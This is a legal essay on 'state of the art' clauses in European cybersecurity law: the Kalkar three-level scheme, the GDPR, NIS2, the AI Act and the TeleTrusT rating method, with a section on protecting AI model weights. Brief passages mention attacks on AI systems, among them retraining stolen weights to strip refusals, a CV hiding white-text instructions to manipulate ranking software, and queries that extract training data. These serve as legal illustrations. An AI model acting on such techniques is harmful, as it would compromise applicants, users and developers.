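# "State of the art" clauses in cybersecurity law, and what they would require for AI model weights

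## What "state of the art" means in law

A "state of the art" clause requires safety or security measures to take account of the best that technology currently offers, but does not name those measures. Several European laws contain one, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, and the 2016 NIS Directive, the EU's first general cybersecurity law, which has since been replaced. Neither law defines the phrase. A company subject to such a clause has to work out for itself what the clause currently requires, and a regulator or judge may later disagree.

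Lawyers call the technique a dynamic reference. The legal text refers to something outside itself that changes over time, so the duty can change without an amendment. Much of the thinking about how to read such references comes from Germany, particularly from a 1978 case about a nuclear reactor.

### Fixed rules and open standards

Anyone who drafts technical law has to choose between two kinds of trouble. A rule that names a technique or a number tells people exactly what to do, and then goes out of date. A phrase that refers to the current level of technology stays current but leaves people unsure what they have to do. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of this choice, located the difference in timing. A rule has its content before people act. A standard acquires its content only afterwards, when somebody decides whether what they did was good enough. ("Standard"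 here means an open norm such as "reasonable care", and has nothing to do with the technical standards that bodies like ISO publish.)

Massachusetts defines encryption using a fixed number that a regulator can update. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 1*, the definitions section of the state's data breach statute, counts data as "encrypted" if they have passed through "a 128-bit or higher algorithmic process" and nobody is likely to make sense of them without the key. If a thief takes encrypted data but not the key, the company has not suffered a "breach of security" under the statute. A company can check whether it meets the 128-bit requirement by reading the product's specification. The legislature evidently expected the figure to become outdated, because the same section lets the state's consumer-affairs regulator revise the definition to reflect technological advances.

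That regulator's own rules on protecting residents' data contain the open version. Their earlier definition of encryption required an algorithmic process or an alternative at least as secure. A revision of 17 August 2009 made the definition more technology-neutral, according to Goodwin Procter's *Massachusetts Data Security Rules Amended Again* (2009), a law firm's note to clients. Encryption now means turning data into "a form in which meaning cannot be assigned", by any method. In its *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding 201 CMR 17.00*, the Massachusetts Office of Consumer Affairs and Business Regulation said it made the change because it did not want the regulation to delay the adoption of better encryption as new methods appeared.

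The same rules show how a duty can grow without an amendment. They require companies to encrypt portable devices that hold personal information where this is "technically feasible", which means that if technology offers a reasonable way to do it, the company must use it. The regulator advised that laptops met this test, but that there was little or no generally accepted encryption yet for mobile phones and BlackBerries. Phone makers have since built encryption into their products, so the same wording now covers phones. The guidance is out of date, and a company that relied on it instead of the regulation would get the wrong answer about what it must encrypt. A copy on the letterhead of Governor Charles Baker, who took office in 2015, still lists BlackBerries among the devices that companies may be unable to encrypt.

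European authorities defend open clauses for much the same reason. The BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, explains that technology develops faster than legislation, so in many fields referring to the state of the art has worked better than setting concrete technical requirements. Heselhaus (2024), in *Der Stand der Technik im Schweizer Umweltrecht*, a legal opinion for the Swiss environment office, adds two advantages. A plant operator cannot rely on whatever was current when the authority granted the permit. Engineers also keep working on alternatives, which they tend to abandon once a statute rewards one named technique.

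According to Heselhaus, "state of the art" clauses reduce legal certainty. A company cannot tell from the statute alone what it must do. An authority that objects to a company's measures has to prove what the current state of the art is. A court, which normally only applies a standard to the case, must first establish what the general standard is. The clauses save the legislature work but shift much of it to officials and judges, and Heselhaus thinks there is a real danger that they will not keep up, above all in small authorities with few staff.

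The German constitution does not let a statute require companies to follow a named technical standard "as amended". *Wie wirken Standards und Normen im Recht?* (Hübner 2011) explains that parliament must settle the essentials of a law itself, and may not let a private body such as DIN, the German standards institute, change the law by revising a document. An open phrase such as "state of the art" doesn't give a private body that power, but it raises a related objection, that parliament has left the essentials to others. The German Constitutional Court had to answer that objection in the Kalkar case.

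### The Kalkar decision

Section 7 of Germany's Atomic Energy Act allows the authorities to license a nuclear installation only if the applicant takes every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". On 18 December 1972, the authorities issued a first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor, which produces plutonium as it runs, at Kalkar. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued, and a local court dismissed the claim. The higher administrative court of North Rhine-Westphalia thought the dangers of plutonium gave parliament a duty to set more concrete criteria, and it referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

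The German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the section in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978, BVerfGE 49, 89). It held that how precise a law must be depends on its subject and on how severely it restricts people's rights. In technical safety, the court reasoned, rigid rules would hinder technical development and amount to "regression at the expense of safety", while wording open to future developments served as a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". The court acknowledged that a legislature that uses an undefined term shifts the difficulty of deciding what the term means to the agencies and, if somebody sues, to the courts.

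How much difficulty it shifts depends on the term, and the court distinguished three levels to show this. The passage is short and not strictly about reactors, which helps explain why it has long been used outside nuclear law. KAN's *Standardization and the state of the art*, an article from a German commission that deals with workplace safety in technical standards, calls the three-stage model widely accepted.

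**Generally accepted rules of technology** are the lowest level. A judge only has to find out what most practitioners think. Hübner gives a fuller test, under which scientists must recognise the rule as correct, properly trained people in the trade must usually know it, and it must have proved itself over a long period of practice. Evidence is comparatively easy to find. A company that follows a DIN standard is presumed to have met this level, although an opponent may rebut the presumption by showing that the standard is out of date. The weakness, as the German Federal Constitutional Court noted, is that majority opinion lags behind the technology.

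**The state of the art** is the middle level. It drops the requirement of general recognition and practical confirmation, so majority opinion among practitioners no longer settles whether a measure qualifies. The court conceded that this makes the relevant facts harder to establish and assess. *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'* (Schmitz 2022) says the judge has to enter into the technicians' controversies. Experts will disagree about which measure protects best and whether it is ready for use, and the judge must decide between them. A measure need not be common practice, but it must be fit for practical use. The explanatory memorandum to Germany's IT Security Act, which the BSI reproduces, describes the state of the art as advanced processes whose practical suitability appears assured.

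**The state of science and technology** is the highest level, and the one the Atomic Energy Act uses. The judge looks to the latest scientific knowledge. On Schmitz's reading, it doesn't matter whether anyone can yet put that knowledge into practice. Heselhaus concludes that, where the risk is high, somebody may have to invent the missing technology before the activity can go ahead. KAN instead summarises this level as what is technically feasible at present. That summary must be incomplete, because limiting this level to what is feasible would leave very little difference between it and the level below.

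Suppose most firms in an industry protect their administrators' accounts with a password and a code sent by text message. A few use physical security keys, which are on general sale and resist fake login pages far better. A university group has published a more advanced scheme that nobody has turned into a product. The password and texted code would satisfy generally accepted rules of technology. Under the state of the art, the benchmark would be the physical key, even though most of the industry doesn't use it. The state of science and technology would require a firm to consider the university's scheme as well.

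This is what Schmitz means by saying that the middle level shifts the legal benchmark to the front of technical development. Under generally accepted rules, an industry that moves slowly together sets its own standard, and each firm can defend itself by pointing to the others. That defence fails under the state of the art if even a handful of competitors are better protected, provided that the measures they use are actually available to the other firms.

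The judgment's treatment of risk also bears on security law. The German Federal Constitutional Court accepted that a licensed reactor carries some residual risk, and held that the acceptable probability of an accident falls as the possible harm becomes more serious.

### The scheme in EU law

The Kalkar judges were interpreting a German statute under the German constitution, but Schmitz argues that their scheme also works for EU cybersecurity law. The GDPR, the NIS Directive and the EU's telecommunications code all use the phrase "state of the art", but none of them defines it or offers a method for applying it. The three levels partly fill this gap by defining "state of the art" by its position between the other two. The test does not depend on anything specific to reactors, so it can be applied to any field of technology. It also fits the way security measures mature, from research to product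 to common practice. Schmitz treats the criterion as objective, meaning that it depends on what the market offers. A particular company's means matter, if at all, only through other words in the same clause, such as those on cost and risk.

This is a scholar's proposal, and no EU court has to follow it. The Court of Justice of the European Union interprets the terms of EU legislation independently of national law, and a German judgment on a German act does not bind it. An advocate could cite Kalkar there only for its reasoning.

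Even so, the proposal has support from outside Germany. Heselhaus compared EU, German, Austrian and Swiss law, mainly environmental law, and found that the many differently worded clauses fall into the same three types. Under the official guide to the EU's Machinery Directive, as KAN reports it, a technical solution is state of the art if it is the most effective means, is generally available on the market and comes at a reasonable cost. Solutions still under development do not count. This definition is very close to the German middle level, but it includes reasonable cost, which Schmitz keeps outside the definition. Two lawyers could therefore agree about what a company should have done and still disagree about which words of the clause required it.

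EU drafters do not use the phrase consistently. In the German text of the EU's regulation on medical devices, Heselhaus finds a plain "state of the art" for developing software, a "newest" state of the art for updating clinical evaluation plans, a "generally acknowledged" state of the art for the risks that remain to patients, and the "state of science and technology" for designing clinical trials. "Generally acknowledged state of the art" straddles two of the German levels. Heselhaus concludes that the meaning of "state of the art" depends on the provision, even within a single statute. Schmitz's claim therefore holds best where the phrase is unqualified, as in the GDPR and the NIS Directive. Where a drafter has added an adjective, the three levels help to frame the question of which standard applies but do not answer it.

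### Patents and product liability

"State of the art" has two other meanings in law. In European patent law, it means everything that was available to the public before the filing date of a patent application. An invention is new if it is not part of the state of the art. A publicly available method counts even if it is obscure or useless.

In product liability law, the phrase refers to a defence. Under the EU's 1985 directive, as Schmitz summarises it, a manufacturer escapes liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product went into circulation. The defence depends on what people could have known at that date, whereas a security clause imposes a continuing duty that depends on what people could have done.

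### Model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer starts with nearly random numbers, runs enormous quantities of text and other data through the model, and adjusts the numbers slightly each time to improve its predictions. For the largest models, this takes vast amounts of computing and money. The result is a set of files. The software that runs a model is fairly simple by comparison, so those files contain nearly all the value of the training, and anyone who copies them can run the model on their own suitable hardware.

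A theft of weights cannot be undone. A stolen password can be changed and a stolen bank card cancelled, but copied weights run without any contact with the developer, who cannot switch them off and may never learn how many further copies exist. A court order reaches only the people the court can find. Monitoring and account bans work only on the developer's own servers, and a thief with some skill can retrain the model to remove its refusals. The owner's only advantage is that newer models eventually make the stolen one less valuable.

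Protection therefore has to work before the theft, and the question is how a law should describe it. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a study of how specific the regulation of advanced AI should be, applies its framework to nine safety practices, including securing model weights. The case for a state of the art clause rests on the weaknesses of the alternatives. A fixed list of controls would reflect the attackers known when the legislature passed it. Generally accepted rules of technology would be a weak benchmark, because only a few companies hold the most capable models and there is hardly any settled trade practice. A standard based on the state of science and technology could forbid a company to keep such a model until somebody had built defences that so far exist only in research papers.

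That leaves the middle level, which requires the fact-finding that the Kalkar court warned about. This would be unusually hard here, because companies have good reason to keep the details of their security secret, and many of the experts who could tell a judge what is possible work for the companies whose precautions would be in dispute.

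## Which clause applies and how strictly it binds

Establishing the state of the art starts with identifying which clause applies. The European clauses differ in whom they bind, how much weight the state of the art carries, and which date matters for judging a company's measures, so the same measure can satisfy one clause and fall short of another on the same day.

Which clause applies depends mainly on what the company is protecting. Articles 25 and 32 of the GDPR apply to anyone who handles personal data. Article 32 binds both the controller, which decides why and how to process the data, and the processor, which handles them on a controller's behalf. Article 25, on building data protection into a system from the design stage, binds only the controller. NIS2, the 2022 directive that replaced the NIS Directive, protects the networks behind services such as energy, hospitals and cloud computing.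 The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU regulation on hardware and software products that connect to a device or network, and most of its duties fall on manufacturers. The AI Act's cybersecurity article covers "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes software for screening job applicants and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. (The most capable general-purpose models come under a separate provision, Article 55.)

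| Clause | Whom it binds | Wording on the state of the art | Other factors in the clause | Moment of judgment | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 25(1) | Controllers | "Taking into account the state of the art", they "shall" implement appropriate measures | Cost; nature, scope, context and purposes of processing; risk to people | When choosing the means of processing, and again during processing | 25 May 2018 |
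| GDPR, Article 32(1) | Controllers and processors | Same wording as Article 25 | Same factors | Throughout processing | 25 May 2018 |
| NIS2, Article 21(1) | "Essential and important entities", through national law | "Taking into account the state-of-the-art", measures "shall ensure" an appropriate level of security | Relevant standards; cost; exposure to risk; size; likelihood and severity of incidents | Throughout operation | 18 October 2024, but many national laws came later |
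| German BSI Act (BSIG), section 30 | The same entities in Germany | Measures "should comply with" the state of the art (*sollen … einhalten*) | As in NIS2 | Throughout operation | 6 December 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Annex I | Manufacturers | Products "shall" protect confidentiality, such as by encrypting relevant data "by state of the art mechanisms" | The manufacturer's risk assessment | When the product goes on the market; handling of vulnerabilities continues through the support period | 11 December 2027 |
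| AI Act, Article 8(1) with Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Systems "shall comply" with the requirements, taking into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art" | Intended purpose; risk management; circumstances and risks | When the system goes on the market or into service, with consistent performance afterwards | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

NIS2 is a directive, so it requires member states to pass laws and does not itself bind private companies. According to *NIS-2* (2026), a presentation by the law firm CMS, eight countries, including France, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain, had still not finished passing theirs in March 2026. Belgium's law had been in force since October 2024. A group with subsidiaries in several countries therefore has to check each national law, because the wording can change when a country transposes the directive, as it did in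 Germany.

### What the verbs require

Most of the clauses use "taking into account". Under that wording, a company has to weigh the state of the art and reach a level of security appropriate to the risk. *Article 32 Security of processing*, the GDPR's security article as the UK publishes it, lists the state of the art first, followed by the costs of implementation, the nature and purposes of the processing, and the risk to people. A controller can knowingly reject a better measure because it is expensive and would remove little risk, and still comply. But it will struggle to show that it took the state of the art into account if it never found out what that was. Where the risk is serious and the better measure is cheap, the controller has to adopt it.

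The same wording also protects companies. Under recital 81 of NIS2 (reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*), the assessment should include the state of the art, standards and cost "to avoid imposing a disproportionate financial and administrative burden". A regulator who must take the state of the art into account can hardly fault a hospital for lacking a defence that nobody can yet obtain.

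Germany's wording is stricter than that of NIS2, which sets only minimum rules and so left Germany free to go further. Under section 30(2) of the BSIG, measures *sollen den Stand der Technik einhalten* ("should comply with the state of the art"). The earlier German rule for critical infrastructure used the same verb. German lawyers usually read *soll* in a statute as "must, unless the case is unusual". A German electricity company therefore starts from the state of the art and needs a reason to go below it. Under the directive's own wording, it would start from the risk and treat the state of the art as one consideration among several.

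In practice the gap is probably narrower than the verbs suggest. Section 30(1) requires proportionate measures and lists cost as a factor, and excessive cost is an obvious reason for an exception. The penalties also attach to a different paragraph from the state-of-the-art clause. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der NIS-2-Richtlinie* (2025), which rewrote the BSIG, provides for fines against anyone who intentionally or negligently fails to take the measures in section 30(1), or takes them incorrectly, incompletely or late. The provision on fines does not mention the state of the art, so to fine a company for outdated security, the BSI would have to argue that the company had taken the required measures incorrectly.

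A company that does not properly document its compliance faces a separate fine, so a written explanation is valuable to any German company that knowingly stays below the state of the art. The explanation also matters to its directors, who under section 38 must implement and supervise the measures and compensate the company for damage they cause by a culpable breach. Under section 39, operators of critical installations must also prove their compliance to the BSI every three years through audits, tests or certificates. The Bundestag adopted both sections as the government had drafted them.

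Compliance is easier for federal authorities than for private companies, which have to work out for themselves what level of security the act requires. Federal authorities have to follow the BSI's minimum standards and its catalogue of baseline protections, and under section 44 doing so generally guarantees that they have met section 30. The BSI must keep revising the catalogue in line with the state of the art.

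"At least" does a different job. Article 21(2) of NIS2 contains ten items that the measures "shall include at least", such as incident handling, backups, supply chain security and a policy on cryptography. A company cannot argue that its sector has no use for incident handling, or that backups cost too much to have at all. But the list mostly fixes subjects and leaves the level open. A company with a cryptography policy has covered that item on paper, and whether the policy prescribes a sound algorithm is still a question for Article 21(1). Two of the items most relevant to theft, encryption and multi-factor authentication, apply only "where appropriate". (For cloud companies, data centres and some other digital businesses, the Commission has set more detailed requirements in an implementing regulation.)

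Under Article 21(4), a company that finds it lacks one of the minimum measures listed in paragraph 2 must correct this "without undue delay". This duty does not refer to the state of the art. The GDPR's list is less strict. Article 32 introduces encryption, resilience, recovery and regular testing with the words "including inter alia as appropriate", so a controller may omit an item that does not suit its processing.

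In the Cyber Resilience Act, "state of the art" describes the encryption itself, so a manufacturer that relies on encryption to keep data confidential cannot use this clause to defend an obsolete algorithm. The clause does not mention cost, but it does give the manufacturer some discretion, because encryption is only an example (it follows "such as") and the requirement applies only where the manufacturer's risk assessment makes it relevant.

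The strictest version is in Article 4a of the AI Act, which the EU added in July 2026. The article lets providers use sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to find and correct bias in their systems. Providers must meet every condition in a list, including "state-of-the-art security and privacy-preserving measures", so a provider whose security is merely adequate loses the permission. The condition includes no instruction to weigh the measures against their cost.

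### Article 15 of the AI Act

Under the official text of the AI Act in the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The article does not contain the phrase "state of the art" or require cybersecurity to meet that standard, although people often say it does. Technical solutions for cybersecurity must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Where appropriate, they must include measures against attacks specific to AI, including tampering with training data, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality.

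The EU AI Act's "state of the art" clause is in Article 8(1), which governs all the requirements for high-risk systems, from data quality to human oversight. Under the European Commission's *Article 8*, systems must comply with those requirements "taking into account" their purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The preamble links this clause to cybersecurity. Under the European Commission's *Recital 74*, systems should meet an appropriate level of cybersecurity "in accordance with the generally acknowledged state of the art". "In accordance with" is stronger than "taking into account", but a recital only helps to interpret an article and creates no duty of its own, so Article 8(1) prevails where the two differ.

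A lawyer arguing that a provider broke Article 15 has to begin with the system's purpose and risks and show that its security was not appropriate to them. The state of the art is evidence of what the provider could have done, but showing that a better product was on sale would not be enough.

Article 8(1) also refers to the state of the art "on AI and AI-related technologies". That phrase clearly covers defences against poisoned training data, but it is less clear whether it covers the ordinary locks, passwords and network controls around a server. Recital 74 has no such limit, which supports including them. It would also be odd if a provider had to keep up with research on poisoned data but not with password security.

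"Generally acknowledged" most likely lowers the level, because it adds a requirement of general recognition that the German middle level lacks. Suppose a handful of leading firms use a new defence that works in practice, but specialists still argue about how good it is. The defence could count under plain "state of the art", but probably not under Article 8(1) until the argument had largely settled. Medical device makers have worked with the longer phrase for more time, and their risk management standard, ISO 14971, supports this reading. It equates the phrase with what people in the field currently accept as good practice, which need not be the most advanced solution.

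However, the required level need not be as low as generally accepted rules of technology. Hübner's test for those rules includes a long record in practice, but specialists can acknowledge a measure much sooner. After someone publishes a serious flaw in a widely used program, experts may agree on the fix within days, long before most firms have installed it. The most sensible reading is that the AI Act refers to measures that informed specialists broadly accept as good current protection, whether or not most providers have adopted them. No court has decided the point, since the high-risk rules do not yet apply. The AI Act provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, and these may settle part of it.

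Taken literally, the Commission's plain-language summary of Article 8 sets a standard well above what the article requires. In it, the Commission tells providers to take account of "the latest developments in AI technology", which is close to the state of science and technology, the highest German level. The Commission notes that its summaries have no legal force. A compliance officer who relied on this one would aim too high, which is safer than aiming too low.

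The qualifier matters most for attacks specific to AI, because specialists agree on few defences against them. Where they agree on none, Article 8(1) supplies no benchmark, and the provider has only the word "appropriate" to go by. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and notes that scholars had paid little attention to them.

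Article 9 may require more of providers than Article 15, the cybersecurity article. It requires them to eliminate or reduce the risks they identify to health, safety and fundamental rights "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development, and a defence can be feasible before it is generally acknowledged. Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate.

### Duties at sale and duties in use

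Under the GDPR, the duty lasts as long as the processing. Article 32 requires the "ongoing" confidentiality and resilience of systems and a process for regularly testing security measures. Article 25 also applies the duty earlier, when the controller is choosing how to process the data. A controller that chose suitable measures in 2020 can still be in breach in 2026 if technology has improved and the controller has not responded. NIS2 is similar, since the measures must suit the risks to the systems the company currently uses.

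Product law mostly assesses a product as of the moment it goes on the market. Suppose a hospital buys a device in 2028 that encrypts stored scans with an algorithm everybody considers sound, and researchers break the algorithm in 2032. The discovery does not make the original design improper, because a regulator would judge it by what was available when the device went on the market. The manufacturer does have to deal with vulnerabilities during the support period, so it may owe the hospital an update. But the hospital is still processing patients' data in 2032, so it has to meet the state of the art in 2032, even if the manufacturer's support has ended and the only remedy is a new device.

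The AI Act combines the two approaches. Providers must design and develop a system to an appropriate level of security, which suggests that security is judged at the time of sale. The system must also "perform consistently" in that respect throughout its lifecycle. This could mean keeping its original level of security, or keeping that level appropriate as attackers improve. The second reading fits better with Article 9, which requires providers to review and update their risk management throughout a system's life, and with Article 8(1), which links risk management to the other requirements. It is therefore safer for providers to plan for updates.

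### The 2026 amendments

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, postpones the requirements on providers from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for recruitment. For AI that is high-risk because it is a regulated product or part of one, the new date is 2 August 2028. The legislators postponed the requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

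They did not change Article 8 or Article 15. Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, an unofficial copy of the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, has the same wording for Article 15 as the Commission's earlier copy.

The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. If a provider lawfully puts a single unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. For all other systems the exemption has no end date, which gives providers a reason to leave old designs alone and works against the purpose of a dynamic reference.

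For AI in machinery, the duty will come from rules under the Machinery Regulation. The European Parliament and Council decided that the high-risk requirements would not apply directly to machines and told the Commission to write corresponding rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The July regulation also repeats in the AI Act a rule already in the Cyber Resilience Act. A high-risk system that falls under both laws counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it fulfils those of the Cyber Resilience Act, in so far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. The rule does not cover accuracy or robustness. A provider that relies on it does the work only once, but may face a slightly higher standard for encryption, because the Cyber Resilience Act's wording then applies, and it refers to "state of the art" encryption without the words "generally acknowledged". The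 Cyber Resilience Act has been in force since 10 December 2024, but according to the German law firm SZA (2026), it applies in full only from the end of 2027.

The GDPR's wording has been more stable. Under the July regulation, the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from specified exceptions such as the one for correcting bias. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU, and the first paragraph of Article 32 in that version has not been amended. A change in August 2025 concerned only how codes of conduct and certificates help to demonstrate compliance. More changes may follow in the EU. The package that the Commission proposed in November 2025 included the AI amendments, and other parts of it concern data protection. The Commission has also proposed a directive amending NIS2, and CMS listed that proposal in March 2026. Proposals do not change anyone's duties until the Parliament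 and the Council adopt them, and a change to NIS2 would then normally need national legislation too. Anyone judging a past incident should use the consolidated text that applied on the date of the incident.

### A company under two clauses

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. It trained the model on past applications, which makes it a controller of that data, and it runs the software on its own servers for employers, which makes it a processor of the new applications. Article 32 of the GDPR binds it in both roles. Recruitment software is also high-risk under the AI Act, so Articles 8 and 15 of that Act are relevant too.

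The company launches the product in June 2027. In 2028 researchers show that carefully chosen queries can make models of this kind reproduce passages from the applications they were trained on. Two suppliers start selling a filter that blocks most such queries. Some specialists recommend it, and others think attackers will soon bypass it.

Under the GDPR, the company has to consider the filter straight away. The filter is on sale, and disagreement among specialists does not disqualify it if the evidence shows it works. Applications can contain details about health, family and past employers, so the harm from a leak could be serious. If the filter is affordable, the company will probably have to install it or use something as good.

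The AI Act adds nothing at this point, because the product was on the market before 2 December 2027 and its design has not changed significantly. In 2029 the company replaces the model with one that has a very different design, and Article 15 begins to apply. Article 15 covers attacks on confidentiality, among other threats. But if specialists still disagree about the filter, it is not yet part of the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, and the company could argue that other measures achieve an appropriate level of cybersecurity. That argument would not help the company under the GDPR, which it has to satisfy separately.

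For other attacks, the AI Act is the stricter law. An applicant might hide white text in a CV instructing the software to rank that CV first. This exposes nobody's personal data, so Article 32 of the GDPR barely applies. Article 15 of the AI Act covers it directly, as an input designed to make the model err. A company that had prepared only for the GDPR might have no defence against it.

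## How to establish whether a measure is state of the art

Whether the recruitment company had to install the new filter depended on facts about the filter: whether suppliers sold it, whether it worked, and what specialists thought of it. The best-known method for establishing such facts comes from TeleTrusT, the German IT security association, which has published a guide to the state of the art since 2016. Bartels, Barth and colleagues (2023), who wrote the 2023 edition, based their ratings on the three levels in the Kalkar decision. With a few additions, their method becomes a procedure of six steps:

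1. State what the measure has to protect, and against what kind of attack.
2. List the measures that could do this, including those the company doesn't use.
3. Rate each one for recognition among experts and for proof in practice, and write down the reasons.
4. Use the ratings to place each measure on the three-level scale, then compare the effectiveness of those that are ready for use.
5. Date the finding and keep the evidence for it.
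6. Set a date for the next review, and name the events that would bring it forward.

### The goal and the candidates

"Keep customer data confidential" is too vague a goal, because no single measure stops every attack on confidentiality. Full disk encryption protects a laptop stolen while switched off, but not against an intruder who gets in over the network while an employee is logged in. For most technical measures in their guide, Bartels and colleagues therefore list the threats the measure counters as well as the general objective it serves, such as confidentiality or availability. A company that copies this format will notice more quickly when it is comparing measures that solve different problems.

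The 2023 edition covers 30 technical topics, from password checks to network segmentation, and 12 organisational ones. It is a convenient list of candidate measures, but it is not exhaustive and is not presented as exhaustive.

The candidates also have to be specific. UNINET, an Austrian consultancy with staff on the task force behind the guide, gives multi-factor authentication as an example of a state of the art measure in its slides, *TeleTrusT Handreichung Stand der Technik zur Umsetzung zukunftsfähiger Sicherheitskonzepte* (2025). That category includes both codes sent by text message and physical security keys, and Bartels and colleagues warn that the methods are not all equivalent. A company should rate them separately, because a single rating for "multi-factor authentication" would give texted codes credit for the strength of security keys.

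### The rating

The TeleTrusT guide (Bartels et al.) defines the state of the art as the "best performance of an IT security measure available on the market" for achieving the legal objective. It assesses a measure using a template of simply worded questions about its recognition among experts and its proof in practice. Each question has three possible answers, one for each of the three levels, and the assessor has to justify the one chosen. The answers earn points, and the averages place the measure on a chart with proof in practice along the bottom and recognition up the side.

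In this example, with invented questions and scores, a company rates a new tool by scoring each answer from one to three. For proof in practice, it gives the tool two points for how long it has been on sale, one for how many organisations use it and two for whether independent tests exist, an average of 1.7. For recognition, it gives three points for what government agencies think of the tool, two for what independent researchers think and three for what professional bodies think, an average of 2.7. The tool would sit high on the chart and left of centre, which is typical of a measure that experts like but few people have used for long.

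A line on the chart marks market entry. Measures to its left belong to the state of science and technology, even if experts rate them highly. Once on the market, measures are state of the art and appear to the right of the line. As they become more standardised, they move towards the generally accepted rules of technology in the upper right. Measures at the bottom have little or no recognition, and nobody should use them. The market-entry line is easy to apply because a price list or release note proves the date. The chart has no such line between the state of the art and the generally accepted rules, and UNINET labels that boundary a gradual transition.

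The definition refers to the *best* performance, but the chart's two scales rate a measure's maturity. Bartels and colleagues assume, without testing, that each measure suits its purpose. This gap matters to anyone who relies on the chart in a dispute, because a mediocre product and an excellent one can land in the same place on it if both have been on sale for five years and have supporters. The fourth step of the procedure therefore includes a separate comparison of effectiveness. The guide supports this addition. It warns that a company cannot prove its position by rating its measures once and installing patches, but has to compare them regularly with the alternatives on the market.

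Market entry alone is also too low a threshold. If every new product became state of the art on the day it went on sale, a single start-up could raise the legal duty of an entire industry by selling an unproven product. German doctrine also expects a measure to be fit for practical use, and elsewhere in the guide Bartels and colleagues require that a product has been "tested successfully in practice". The sensible reading is that a measure must be on the market and there must be some evidence that it works outside the laboratory.

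Averaging also lets a measure with a long record and many users keep most of its score when somebody publishes a way to break it. If the published method works against the company's own version of the measure, that should override the score.

Euro Security's *TeleTrusT publishes updated guide 'State of the Art in IT Security'* (2025) describes the 2025 edition as completely revised. UNINET presented the same definition and the same kind of chart in April 2025, a few months before that edition appeared. Much of the added material covers new topics. Clyde & Co's *Recalibrating IT security* (2025), a law firm's summary, mentions business continuity, crisis planning and controls against attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with a model's training or hiding instructions in the text it reads.

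### From research to retirement

A measure starts in research and becomes state of the art when it reaches the market. As more organisations adopt it and experts come to agree on it, it joins the generally accepted rules of technology. The German edition of TeleTrusT's guide, *Handreichung Stand der Technik* (2018), described only these three stages. By 2023 the guide had a fourth, in which a measure loses its recognition and companies should stop using it.

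In the 2018 version, an old measure could remain among the generally accepted rules indefinitely. The fourth stage in the 2023 edition fixes this by covering products that attackers have compromised or that the manufacturer no longer supports. Shops may still sell these products, so being on the market does not show that a measure is fit for use.

A measure that nobody has broken can also stop being state of the art if a clearly better one comes on sale. The older measure may still satisfy the generally accepted rules, but it is no longer the best on the market. The review therefore has to look at alternatives as well as news of broken products.

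Post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand attack by quantum computers, shows how quickly a rating can become doubtful. Bartels and colleagues noted in 2023 that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) expected to finish its standards that year. NIST published the first three in August 2024, a few months after Google's Chrome browser switched on a form of post-quantum protection by default for connections to websites that support it. Yet in April 2025 UNINET used post-quantum cryptography as its example of something not yet state of the art. UNINET labelled the example as constructed, so it illustrated the chart and was not a formal rating. The label was still hard to defend for web connections, where the technology was already in everyday use, but easier to defend for devices such as smartcards, which have much less computing power. A finding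 should therefore specify the use as well as the date.

The company also has to put its finding in writing. Bartels and colleagues point out that the GDPR requires companies to describe and document their measures. A useful record includes the measures the company rejected and its reasons. Without a record, a company that made a careful decision in 2024 may be unable to prove it in 2027.

How often a company should review its measures depends on how fast the technology changes. For encryption, Bartels and colleagues suggest checking every year. TeleTrusT's *State of the art*, which describes how the association maintains the guide, gives a target of a new edition every two years, with smaller revisions in between. A company that reviews its measures only when a new edition comes out could be two years behind on a subject that changes monthly. It should review a measure earlier if the manufacturer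 ends support, an attack is published or a new official recommendation comes out.

### Who writes the guide

The 2023 edition names 34 contributors and their employers, many of which sell security products. CrowdStrike, which had two contributors, sells software that detects attacks on computers, and the guide has a chapter on such software. LANCOM makes routers, and there is a chapter on router security. Detack sells a tool that tests how easily an attacker could recover a company's passwords, and the guide presents such testing as a measure in its own right. The guide credits its contributors collectively, so readers cannot tell who drafted which chapter. TeleTrusT's page *Task Force "State of the art" (in IT security)* lists the current members, a similar mix of vendors, consultants, lawyers and testing companies, and one professor from an Austrian university of applied sciences.

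These companies gain if courts and auditors come to regard their kind of product as a legal requirement. They also know better than almost anyone what customers can buy and how it performs, and a panel without them would know less. Their interest is most likely to affect which measures get a chapter. A product that someone sells has an obvious sponsor on the task force, but turning off an unused service costs nothing and earns nobody any money. (The guide does cover this kind of precaution, under "server hardening".)

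TeleTrusT has some safeguards. Security experts rate each contribution anonymously, and a panel then discusses the results and either accepts the text or rejects it with reasons. But the panel consists of task force members, so the reviewers largely work in the same industry as the authors.

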